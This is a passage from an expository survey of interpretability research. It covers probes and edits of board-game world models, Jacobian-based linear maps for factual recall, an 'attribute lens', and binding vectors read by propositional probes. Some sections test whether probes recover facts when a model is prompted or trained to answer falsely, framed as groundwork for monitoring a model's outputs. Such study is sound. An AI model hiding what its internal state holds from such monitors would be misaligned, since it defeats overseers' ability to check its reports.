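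Write $a(X, Y)$ for the probe's accuracy when the language model trained on text from world $X$ and the probe trains and is scored on labels from world $Y$. Let $T$ be the true world and $A$ the altered one. The model's contribution is $a(T,T) - a(A,T)$, the accuracy that would disappear if the model had learned the wrong world. Measuring it directly would mean training a second language model. But $A$ is just $T$ with three commands exchanged, so Jin and Rinard argue from symmetry that $a(T,A)$ is at least as large as $a(A,T)$. It follows that

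$$a(T,T) - a(A,T) \;\ge\; a(T,T) - a(T,A)$$

The right-hand side needs only a second probe, and if it is positive, so is the model's contribution.

The same experiment tests whether the result extends to new cases. The training programs were 6 to 10 commands long, and each came with its final grid, so the model saw where the robot stands after 6 to 10 commands but never after 1 to 5 or 11 to 15. For both linear and non-linear probes, the gap between true and altered labels was positive for both groups, and also when the probe was trained on one group and tested on the other.

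| Strongest probe (approximate figures) | Accuracy | Accuracy minus altered-world accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After 6 to 10 commands | 51% | 15 points |
| After 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 commands | 58% | 7 points |

The gap suggests that the model represents the unfamiliar cases less well, although accuracy alone would suggest the opposite. The two measures may disagree because a probe can carry out one or two commands on its own.

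Jin and Rinard also found a flaw in the control from their earlier study. That control used programs the model had written after seeing the true final grid, so the text contained clues to the true meanings. The new version replaces the final grid with a copy of the starting grid.

The method works only in a narrow range of cases. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the gap fell to about zero, because the robot mostly traced a mirror image of its true path and the two sets of labels were nearly the same. A gap of zero is therefore not evidence against the model. For ordinary language, it may be impossible to say what the altered world would be, as in their example of a world where "dog" is an adverb.

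### Black and white, or mine and yours

Board games make a hard test case because the true state is always known but rarely obvious from the last few moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game.

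Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as "E3", with no board, colours or rules. On new games, the model's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorized games can't explain this, because a second model, trained without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on the full test set.

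They then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. The linear probe did little better on the trained network than on an untrained one, while a two-layer probe was nearly perfect, so they concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network but relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

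| Squares misclassified, best layer (%) | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty; untrained network (Li, Hopkins and colleagues) | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Black, white or empty; Othello-GPT (Li, Hopkins and colleagues) | 20.4 | 1.7 |
| Black, white or empty; Othello-GPT (Nanda and colleagues) | 25.0 | 1.3 |
| Mine, yours or empty; Othello-GPT (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.4 | not reported |

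The linear probe fails for the same arithmetic reason as in the lamp example. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc is "mine" and 0 if it is "yours", and let $b$ be 1 if it is Black's turn and 0 if it is White's. The disc is black exactly when $m$ and $b$ are equal. No weighted sum of $m$ and $b$ can detect that, so a linear probe for "black" fails even if the hidden state contains both facts. It can still tell which squares are empty. A probe that found every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be wrong about 24% of the time, close to the error rates both groups measured.

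Someone watching the game would naturally label the pieces black and white, but "mine" and "yours" are more useful for listing legal moves, because the same rule then works for both players. Consistent with this, some of the model's attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention step) attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a model. Their example is a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of a distance. The neuron could be described as a non-linear representation of distance or as a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law. A researcher who tries enough labellings may also find one that fits by luck. An intervention can show whether the labelling matches something the model uses.

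### Changing the board by adding a vector

To turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the mover's, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the linear probe's "mine" direction for that square to the hidden state at each layer, leaving the list of moves unchanged. If the model uses the direction as the probe does, its predictions should follow the rules on the edited board. Moves that were legal only because they trapped the changed disc should disappear from the predictions, and moves that trap the opponent's discs between the newly placed disc and the changed one should appear.

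The score works as follows. If the edited board has $N$ legal moves, take the model's top $N$ choices, then add the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing from them. One wrong choice therefore counts as two errors. The averages come from 1,000 positions:

| Average errors | No edit | Gradient edit with the two-layer probe | Adding the linear probe's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
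| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The gradient edit, the older method of Li, Hopkins and colleagues, changes the hidden state in small steps until the two-layer probe's output matches the desired board. They had to repeat it at several layers, because after a single edit the next layer partly restored the original disc. They also tried it on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where it cut the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have seen those boards in training, so it must apply something like the rules to whatever the edited hidden state contains.

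The simple addition did at least as well, so in Othello-GPT the direction used to read the board state can also be used to change it. This is much stronger evidence for the "mine" and "yours" labels than the 0.4% error rate, because edits based on labels that fitted by luck would not be expected to produce the right legal moves.

### Chess games between people

Random Othello games are artificial training data. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, notes that the same techniques had worked poorly on a network trained on human Othello games, and suspects that about 130,000 games were too few. Karvonen trained a 50-million-parameter transformer on 16 million human chess games, one character at a time. The model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes, with pieces labelled as "mine" or "yours", correctly identified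 the contents of a square 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network.

For the intervention, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move, such as a pawn on C2, and subtracted the probe's vector for "my pawn on C2". This edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%.

A model that had merely stopped moving that pawn would also score well on this test, but a second result is evidence against that explanation. After the edit, the share of the model's moves that were legal on the original board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%. Karvonen attributes the drop to the model moving other pieces onto the vacated square, such as a queen to C2, which is legal only if the pawn is gone. The edit was less clean than in Othello, however, because it also made the probe's readout of the other pawns less clear.

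The chess model also held information about the players' skill. A linear probe distinguished weak players (rated below 1550) from strong ones (above 2050) with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen steered the model with a skill vector, the difference between its average activations on strong players' games and on weak players' games. This raised the model's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves, but only from 69.6% to 72.3% in games from the normal starting position. One explanation is that random moves look like bad play, so the model continues the game badly unless the vector counteracts this.

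### One board or many local rules?

Sceptics argue that a network can pass all these tests by using a collection of local rules, without a coherent representation of the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, begin with a simplified Connect Four that ends only when the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random, with no information about the grid, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Predicting legal next moves is therefore weak evidence of a world model.

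Vafa, Chen and colleagues propose two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states and a continuation is legal in only one of them, the model should allow it only after the sequence that leads to that state. Their main example is a set of transformers trained on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. These models chose valid turns almost every time, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. But the models passed the same-state test for only 5% to 50% of states. The model trained on shortest routes also handled detours badly. When the researchers replaced a tenth of its turns with the valid turn it ranked lowest, only 6% of its routes remained valid.

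This counterexample shows that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee a coherent map. The exact scores deserve some caution because they depend on the test's probability cutoff. A model fails the same-state test if any step in 30 sampled continuations has a probability above 1% after one sequence and below 1% after the other. For the model trained on random walks, lowering the cutoff to 0.01% raised the score from 46% to 79%.

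Vafa, Chen and colleagues ran the same tests on the two networks from the original Othello study:

| Othello network | Same board, same continuations | Different boards, distinguishing continuations found | Games still legal with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on championship games | 0% | 27% | 5% |
| Trained on random games | 98% | 100% | 97% |

The network trained on random games, whose board Nanda and colleagues read and edited, passes easily, but the championship network fails. It may fail on different boards partly because a model that imitates experts should give legal but foolish moves almost no probability. That would not explain its illegal moves after a detour. There were also signs of a problem in the older measures, where its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time and even the two-layer probe misread 9.4% of its squares.

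Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, which tests whether a network uses the board when it learns something new. They gave every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a small sample, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that lead to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello did so 70.3% of the time, and one without that training 70.8%. The networks tended to treat boards alike if they had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one to write out the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. They conclude that such networks recover "enough of" the board to find the next move, and cite a 2024 analysis that described an Othello model as a "bag of heuristics".

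One reply is that this test measures how a network learns from further training, while probes and edits concern what it already computes. A network could compute the whole board for one purpose and still not use it when learning arbitrary labels. "Enough of the board" also doesn't fit the linear probe results on Othello-GPT very well, since the probe's 99.6% accuracy covers every square, whether or not that square affects the next move.

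The sceptics' case is stronger late in the game. Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer the full board and the legal moves first became readable. From about move 30 on, the legal moves often became readable first, so in those cases the model can't have derived them from the full board. Few squares are empty by then, and most of them are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Yet editing the model's representation of the board in these late positions still cut the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Othello-GPT seems to use both shortcuts and a board representation, and its later layers may use the board to correct predictions that earlier layers made without it.

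## Linear approximations of how a model recalls facts

The linear Othello probes succeeded only after Nanda and colleagues found the right labels, and any trained probe may have learned part of the answer itself. A linear readout can instead be derived from the model's own computation. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) built such readouts for facts like "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". Each fact has a subject (Miles Davis), a relation (plays the instrument) and an object (trumpet). They asked whether a single affine map could approximate each relation, which in this example means turning the hidden state for any musician into the model's prediction of the instrument.

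The idea of treating a relation as a matrix is older than transformers. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, trace it to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work, which Paccanaro and Hinton later developed under the name "linear relational embedding". In that scheme, every concept is a vector and every relation is a matrix, and multiplying the subject's vector by the relation's matrix should give the object's vector. Unlike Paccanaro and Hinton's system, GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model that Hernandez and colleagues used in most of their experiments, was not designed to work this way.

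### A linear map from the model's derivatives

Earlier research suggested how a transformer recalls a fact. As the model processes the name, its feed-forward steps add information about Miles Davis to the hidden state of the name's last token. Attention then carries the fact that the sentence calls for to the position where the model predicts the next word. Write $s$ for the hidden state of the name's last token at a middle layer. Write $o$ for the final hidden state after "plays the", which the unembedding turns into "trumpet". With $c$ for the rest of the prompt, everything the model does between the two is a function:

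$$o = F(s, c)$$

$F$ involves many layers and is far from linear, but any smooth function is nearly linear close to a given point. Pick one musician, with hidden state $s_0$, and let $W$ be the Jacobian of $F$ there. The Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives: the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number in $o$ changes as the $j$-th number in $s$ changes. The first-order approximation is then

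$$F(s, c) \;\approx\; F(s_0, c) + W(s - s_0) \;=\; Ws + b, \qquad b = F(s_0, c) - W s_0$$

For single numbers instead of vectors, if $F(s) = s^2$ and $s_0 = 3$, the approximation is $6s - 9$. It gives 9.6 at $s = 3.1$, where the true value is 9.61, but 27 at $s = 6$, where the true value is 36.

Calculus therefore promises nothing about musicians whose hidden states are far from $s_0$. The hypothesis is that the same $W$ and $b$ work for them anyway. To get a map that belongs to the relation and not to one person, Hernandez and colleagues averaged over eight examples:

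$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big[F(s_i, c_i) - J_i s_i\big]$$

Here $J_i$ is the Jacobian at example $i$. Each prompt begins with the other seven facts, so that the model is likely to name an instrument and not continue in some other way. The average is a good estimate if the model's departures from linearity, and their slopes, cancel out across subjects. (The Jacobian lens, a related tool, averages over contexts of every kind instead of one relation's prompts.)

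The raw map turned out to be too flat. Transformers rescale hidden states before using them, a step called layer normalisation, so making $s$ twice as long does not double its effect. $W$ can therefore have the right direction and the wrong size. When Hernandez and colleagues moved from one subject's hidden state to another's, the output changed by about 2.5 times what $W$ predicted for athletes' sports and 4.2 times for capital cities. They corrected for this with a single number $\beta$:

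$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

The GPT-J experiments used $\beta = 2.25$ for every relation. At that value, the map's predictions matched the model's 59% of the time on average, compared with 43% at $\beta = 1$.

It is not obvious why a change of scale should change which word comes out on top. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, make the reason visible by rearranging the formula. They also apply $\beta$ to the matching term inside $b$, which gives

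$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[F(s_i) + \beta J_i (s - s_i)\big]$$

The average of $F(s_i)$ over the examples is the same for every subject, so only the other term depends on the subject. If that term is too small, the formula returns much the same instrument for every musician. A larger $\beta$ gives the individual subject more weight.

This procedure needs some tuning, because Hernandez and colleagues also searched for the best layer for each relation. But no step fits a matrix to labelled data.

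### How well the maps match the model

They scored each map in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model have the same top next token:

$$\arg\max_t D\big(\text{LRE}(s)\big)_t \;=\; \arg\max_t D\big(F(s,c)\big)_t$$

$D$ stands for the unembedding and softmax. Edits are computed by running the map backwards, and causality is the share of these edits that make the intended new object the model's top prediction.

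Faithfulness measures whether the map matches the model's answer, regardless of whether that answer is true, although Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model completes correctly. Both scores use only the first token of the object, which makes some relations too easy. When Rohweder and colleagues asked the model OLMo 3 where 91 people had studied, its first token was "University" for 54 of them. A map that always produces "University" would match those 54 answers without identifying any of the institutions.

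The dataset has 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. Of the relations, 26 are factual, eight concern common sense (the colour of a fruit), six are linguistic (the past tense of a verb) and seven are social biases (the gender that the model associates with an occupation). Hernandez and colleagues repeated each test 24 times with different sets of eight examples. These are some of the results for GPT-J:

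| Relation | Faithfulness (%) | Causality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 98 | 94 |
| Country to largest city | 92 | 99 |
| Country to capital | 88 | 99 |
| Person to instrument | 59 | 76 |
| City to country | 44 | 89 |
| Star to constellation | 41 | 27 |
| Person to father | 7 | 28 |
| Company to chief executive | 6 | 31 |

The paper reports a robust linear map for 48% of the relations. The cutoff for that figure seems to be 60% faithfulness, which 22 of the 46 relations with published scores exceed. With a cutoff of 50%, 31 would qualify.

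Other linear methods did worse. One applied the unembedding directly to $s$, and another added to $s$ the average difference between $o$ and $s$. A third computed the same Jacobian map from the name's starting vector, before any layer had processed it. Its low score shows that the map relies on information that the early layers add, not on the identity of the name. The Jacobian map also beat a linear regression trained on eight examples, but that comparison is not very informative, because eight examples are far too few to fit a matrix for GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional hidden states.

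GPT-J correctly names the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method in the comparison matched its answers more than 6% of the time, whichever layer $s$ came from. The results for people's parents were nearly as bad. Hernandez and colleagues point out that the relations with the worst results have people or companies as their objects, and suggest that the set of possible answers is too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer. They conclude that the model retrieves these facts non-linearly. It is also possible that a linear map exists but eight derivatives are a poor way to find it.

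### Why the maps stop working in late layers

For the sport that an athlete plays, the map is faithful when $s$ comes from any layer from 7 to 17 of GPT-J, but its faithfulness drops sharply in later layers. This seems counterintuitive because a later starting point leaves fewer layers to approximate.

Hernandez and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the model also has to use the last token of "Lionel Messi" to predict the next word, which is "plays" in the prompt "Lionel Messi plays the sport of". Late layers would then replace facts about Messi with information that helps predict "plays". This wouldn't harm the final answer if attention had already copied the sport elsewhere.

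They tested this by deleting the words that express the relation, which left the list "LeBron James basketball Roger Federer tennis Lionel Messi", where the word after each name is the sport. With this prompt, faithfulness kept rising in the late layers. An experimenter who probed only the late layers of the ordinary prompt might wrongly conclude that the model never represented the fact linearly.

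### Turning the trumpet into a guitar

If the map is accurate, running it backwards gives an edit. Let $s'$ and $o'$ be the hidden states from a prompt about Cat Stevens, for whom the model predicts "guitar". Writing the map for both musicians and subtracting one equation from the other removes $b$:

$$o' - o \approx \beta W (s' - s), \qquad \Delta s = \frac{1}{\beta} W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

The edit adds $\Delta s$ to the hidden state of "Davis" at one layer, while the prompt still names Miles Davis. Hernandez and colleagues left out the factor $1/\beta$ because larger changes worked better.

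An exact inverse of $W$ makes bad edits. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad o' - o = (1,\; 0.5)$$

The full inverse divides the first number by 2 and the second by 0.1, which gives $\Delta s = (0.5, 5)$. Nearly all of the edit is in the direction that barely affects the output. A change that large may take the hidden state well outside the region where the derivatives are accurate. It also magnifies any error in the small slope. If the true slope were 0.3 instead of 0.1, moving by 5 would change the output by 1.5, three times the intended 0.5.

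A rank-one pseudoinverse inverts only the large slope. The resulting edit is $(0.5, 0)$, which changes the output by $(1, 0)$. This leaves out the 0.5 change in the second coordinate but achieves the larger part of the change with an edit a tenth of the size.

Even when a matrix isn't diagonal, its singular value decomposition, $W = U \Sigma V^{\top}$, pairs directions in $s$ with directions in $o$ and gives each pair one slope, its singular value. The low-rank pseudoinverse $W^{\dagger}$ inverts the $\rho$ largest singular values and sets the rest to zero. The best $\rho$ was 198 for instruments and 68 for capitals, out of a possible 4,096. Beyond a rank of about 256, causality fell while faithfulness stayed level. Directions with small singular values barely affect a readout, but an inverse amplifies them, so a matrix that works well for reading can work badly for writing if it is inverted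 in full.

An edit using the low-rank inverse changed GPT-J's continuation of "Miles Davis plays the" from "trumpet in his band" to "guitar live with his band". A similar edit changed the maker of Siri from Apple to Google, and the model went on to mention Google Maps. The average causality score across all relations was 81%.

To find out how well an edit could work, Hernandez and colleagues also replaced all of $s$ with $s'$, the complete hidden state for Cat Stevens. For the relations they examined layer by layer, the computed edit did about as well as this swap. Two controls that put the answer's own vector in place of the name did worse than the edit, which is evidence that the edit does more than insert the word "guitar" for later layers to copy.

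A swap should change everything the model recalls about the person, while the computed edit is meant to change only the instrument. It is unclear whether the edit is that precise, because Hernandez and colleagues judged side effects by reading sample texts and did not count off-target effects such as a changed birthplace. Their edit is computed entirely from the map, while other editors are trained using the effect of their changes on generated text.

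Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation, even for chief executives. One reason may be that an edit uses only the difference between two outputs, so errors in $b$ cancel. Another is that Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and rank for each relation to maximise causality. The two scores correlated at 0.84 across relations with those settings, and at 0.74 when they chose settings to maximise faithfulness.

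Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, compared directions derived from the inverse with directions learned by a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. To derive the direction for a concept such as "located in France", they applied $W^{\dagger}$ to the model's representation of "France" and scaled the result to length 1. They classified a city by choosing the country whose vector had the largest dot product with the city's hidden state. To move London to France in the model's representation, they used the same vectors, subtracting England's and adding France's at every layer.

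| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Accuracy (%) | Causality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted map, objects read at layer 21 | 81 | 78 |
| Inverted map, objects read at the final layer | 74 | 78 |
| Trained linear classifier | 73 | 69 |
| Average hidden state for each object | 70 | 55 |

When the map ends at the final layer, as in the original method, it is barely better than the trained classifier for reading the representation, but still nine points better for controlling the output. Deriving the direction from the model's computation therefore seems to help mainly with control. The causality scores are not comparable with those for GPT-J above, because Chanin and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the new object became more probable than the old one, even if it was not the top prediction. They also had to leave out relations such as capitals, because each object has only one subject,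 which leaves no examples for testing.

### Facts that the output contradicts

The map for one relation can be applied to any hidden state, whatever the model is about to write, a method Hernandez and colleagues call the attribute lens. The lens applies the map and then the unembedding to a hidden state $h$, giving $D(\text{LRE}(h))$, and shows the most probable objects. On the text "Bill Bradley was a", the lens for sports shows basketball, and the lens for universities shows Princeton. Bradley, a US senator, had played basketball and studied at Princeton.

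They tested the lens on prompts designed to make GPT-J write something false. One version states twice that the capital city of England is Oslo and then starts the sentence a third time. The other states it once and adds the instruction "Repeat exactly". They used 11,891 prompts of each type, all about facts that GPT-J gets right without the misleading text. They applied the lens to the last mention of the subject, here "England".

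| | True object ranked first (%) | True object in the top three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood: model's output | 2 | 41 |
| Repeated falsehood: attribute lens | 54 | 71 |
| Instruction to repeat: model's output | 3 | 25 |
| Instruction to repeat: attribute lens | 63 | 78 |

In more than half of these cases, the hidden state for "England" still led to "London", so the misleading prompt changed the output without erasing the fact. A false statement in a model's output therefore does not show that the model lacks the fact. This is evidence about copying rather than deception, since the prompts all but told the model to write the falsehood.

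The lens would make a poor lie detector on its own. Its first choice was wrong in 37% to 46% of cases for facts the model could recall, so a mismatch between the lens and the model's output can mean that the lens is wrong. A user also has to know in advance which relation to check, and that relation has to have a good linear map.

### Why capitals are linear and fathers are not

The method may explain part of the gap between relations. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on thousands of sentences to reproduce the model's own probabilities for answers to a question, such as whether a sentence is in the past, present or future tense. The probe matched the answers of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 well on tense and on whether a statement is true. The Jacobian method came close only on truth, and Valer and colleagues found it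 slow and sensitive to the choice of $\beta$. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods needed different prompts, which changed the models' answers. Still, it makes a low Jacobian score weaker evidence that the model's computation is non-linear.

Linear approximations also tend to work better for facts that appear often in the training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) counted how often subjects and objects appear together in the training text of three models, then compared the counts with causality scores for each relation. In the OLMo models the correlation was 0.82. Causality averaged above 90% for relations whose pairs had appeared together at least about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. The OLMo models reached this level once the count was high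 enough, regardless of the stage of training.

A linear approximation does not fully explain how OLMo-7B recalls which constellation a star belongs to. A star and its constellation appear together only about 21 times on average in the model's training text. Given a few examples, the model names the correct constellation 84% of the time, but edits made using the approximation succeed only 44% of the time. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls these facts. Their evidence on the role of frequency is also correlational, and frequent facts may differ from rare ones in other ways.

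Rohweder and colleagues examined whether the subject explains why the linear map works for some relations and not others. In OLMo 3, the map matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time for capitals and 7.5% for fathers. They built a readout that ignores the relation, using Jacobians from the prompt "[name] is known for", and checked how high it ranked the model's answer to the actual question. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with how often the linear map matched the model. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. On this account, a relation appears linear when the name alone is enough to bring up the answer, as a country's name does for its capital but a person's name rarely does for their father.

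The account fails for relations with very few or very many possible answers. First names rarely evoke a gender under that prompt, but a linear map can still do well because it only has to choose between two answers. For parents and chief executives, the linear map does much worse than the readout predicts, which fits Hernandez and colleagues' suggestion that hundreds of possible answers are too many. Some low scores occur because the model fails to identify the person, so they are weak evidence about linearity. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the readout's top token was the beginning of "whistleblowing", apparently because the model associated his surname with a law firm known for that work.

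Even a successful map may not encode the relation it is named after. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They trained their maps and scored them against the correct answers rather than the model's answers. The map for the gender associated with an occupation worked about as well on university degrees and character traits, with scores around 65%. Maps that output countries were also partly interchangeable. Christ and colleagues conclude that such maps extract a broad property, like gender or country, from whatever subject they receive. Editing a model by inverting one of these maps might therefore change more than the named relation, though they tested the maps only for reading facts, not for editing them.

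Swapping parts between maps gives a similar result. Rohweder and colleagues tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. Their map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of them. When they replaced the part that depends on the country with the corresponding part of the map for largest cities, it still gave 12 correct capitals. The constant part alone gave none. The constant part seems to specify what is being asked, while the other part seems to supply the country.

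The constant matters less for relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, than for other relations. When Xia and Kalita dropped it and multiplied by $W$ alone, faithfulness fell from 95% to 90% for 14 word-form relations, and from 61% to 40% for other relations. In a comparison of the colours of things in several languages, the matrix alone scored 19%, while adding the constant to $s$ without any matrix scored 45%.

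*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why these linear maps exist. If a subject's vector is the sum of one vector for each of its attributes, such as instrument, birthplace and language, then a linear map can recover each attribute, and the feed-forward step only has to select the one that answers the question. The paper proves that with $R$ relations and $N$ subjects, vectors need only about $R \log N$ numbers to store every fact this way.

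Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 invented subjects, and the models learned vectors of this form. To test whether the feed-forward step only selects from the facts encoded in the subject vector, they froze the trained model, made up new facts, and computed subject vectors that encode them. The frozen model answered many of the new questions, which a lookup table of the old facts could not do. When the vectors were too short to hold all the facts, 78% to 84% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject. Edits in these small models also worked best with a truncated inverse, as in GPT-J.

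Pretrained models have many layers, and the facts they learn are not random. In five such models, Ravfogel and colleagues trained affine maps from a subject's hidden state directly to the unembedding vector of the answer. They also tested three models on a separate set of facts from Wikipedia, where the top choice was right 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. This supports the first half of the theory, that attributes can be read linearly from the subject. The evidence for a selecting step still comes only from the small models.

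## How a model keeps track of which property belongs to which entity

The linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues recover facts that a model learned in training, such as the capital of France. A text can also introduce facts that were not in the training data, such as where two invented people live: "Ann lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome." Swapping the cities changes these facts but leaves the same four concepts in the text, so a readout that only lists active concepts would return Ann, Bob, Paris and Rome both times. To answer a question about where Bob lives, the model has to keep track of which city goes with which person. Researchers call this pairing binding.

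In a decoder-only model, the hidden state for "Ann" cannot contain Paris, because "Paris" comes later in the text. The model has to either record the pairing at "Paris" or later, or mark both words so that it can match them afterwards.

### A matching tag on the name and the place

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found marks of this kind. Their main texts place one person in the capital of, say, France and another in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model adds a binding vector to the hidden state of each name and each country, and that the two members of a pair receive matching ones. For the name $e$ and the country $a$ in pair number $k$:

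$$h_{\text{name}} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad h_{\text{country}} = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The $f$ terms depend on the specific name or country, while the $b$ terms depend only on the pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model searches for the country whose binding vector matches Bob's.

Nobody can observe $b$ on its own, but the difference between the vectors of two pairs is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt took the average hidden state of the second country over 500 texts and subtracted the average for the first country, so that the particular countries cancelled out. They then added this difference to the first country's hidden state and subtracted it from the second's. If the formula is right, this exchanges the tags and leaves the countries alone, and the model should put each person in the other's city. The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA-30b, judged by the original text:

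| Binding vectors exchanged | Question about the first person (%) | Question about the second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Between the countries | 0 | 3 |
| Between the names | 0 | 1 |
| Between the countries and between the names | 97 | 99 |
| Both, using random vectors of the same length | 97 | 100 |

The score compares only the two cities in the text, so 0% means that the model consistently chose the other person's city. The fourth row is the strongest evidence that the model compares tags, because exchanging both the names and the countries cancels out. If the edits merely damaged the hidden states, applying both would do more harm than applying one.

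The vectors also work outside the task they come from. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in capitals texts with three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy. Tags taken from the capitals texts gave 88% accuracy, tags from texts about coloured shapes 71%, and tags from short biographies only 47%. Every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested used such vectors, and the exchange worked better in larger models. But they also found a question-answering task on which the model binds in another way.

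### Building propositions out of word probes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used the tags to read whole propositions, such as that Greg is a nurse. A separate probe for every possible combination of name and property would be impractical, so they combined probes for single words with a measure of how well two tags match. Their texts describe two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food, which makes six propositions. The model was Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 tuned to follow instructions. The readout works as follows:

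1. Four linear probes, for names, countries, occupations and foods, examine every token at layer 20 of 40. Each outputs a value, such as "nurse", or nothing if no value scores above a threshold.
2. For each country, occupation or food found, the method computes a binding similarity with every name found.
3. It pairs the property with the name that has the highest similarity.

The similarity needs the directions that carry the tags. Exchanging one set of tags breaks the pairing and exchanging both restores it, so the effect of changing a name's hidden state depends on what happens to the property's. First derivatives treat each change separately and miss this dependence. Mixed second derivatives capture it. For a small change $x$ to the name's hidden state and $y$ to the property's, their joint effect on how strongly the model pairs the two is approximately

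$$x^{\top} H\, y, \qquad H = U S V^{\top}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of these second derivatives, which gives the method its name, "Hessian-based". The singular value decomposition on the right sorts directions by the strength of the interaction. Feng and colleagues kept the top 50 of 5,120 dimensions as the binding subspace and defined the similarity of two hidden states as

$$d(h_s, h_t) = h_s^{\top}\, U S^2 U^{\top} h_t$$

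The researchers tested the subspace on texts about three people by swapping only the components inside it between two of the names. The model then exchanged those two people's countries. This worked even when one of them was the third person, although the derivatives used to find the subspace came from texts about two people. Swapping the components in random subspaces did not exchange the countries. A subspace trained directly to make the swap succeed in two-person texts also failed when they used it on the second and third person.

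The next table compares the probe with asking the model about each person. "All six" is the share of texts for which the readout contains all six true propositions and no others. "Overlap" is the number of propositions that are both in the readout and true, divided by the number that are in the readout, true, or both. A readout that swaps the two countries and gets everything else right has an overlap of 4/8, or 0.5. When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding subspace with a random one, overlap on the template texts was 0.33, which is about what guessing the pairings would give.

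| Text | Asking: all six (%) | Asking: overlap | Probe: all six (%) | Probe: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 100 | 1.00 | 97 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 93 | 0.98 | 55 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 40 | 0.78 | 26 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences, "Always answer the opposite" | 7 | 0.49 | 98 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, same instruction | 4 | 0.48 | 55 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish, same instruction | 6 | 0.51 | 24 | 0.76 |
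| Stories in Spanish, after training to answer wrongly | 0 | 0.00 | 9 | 0.68 |

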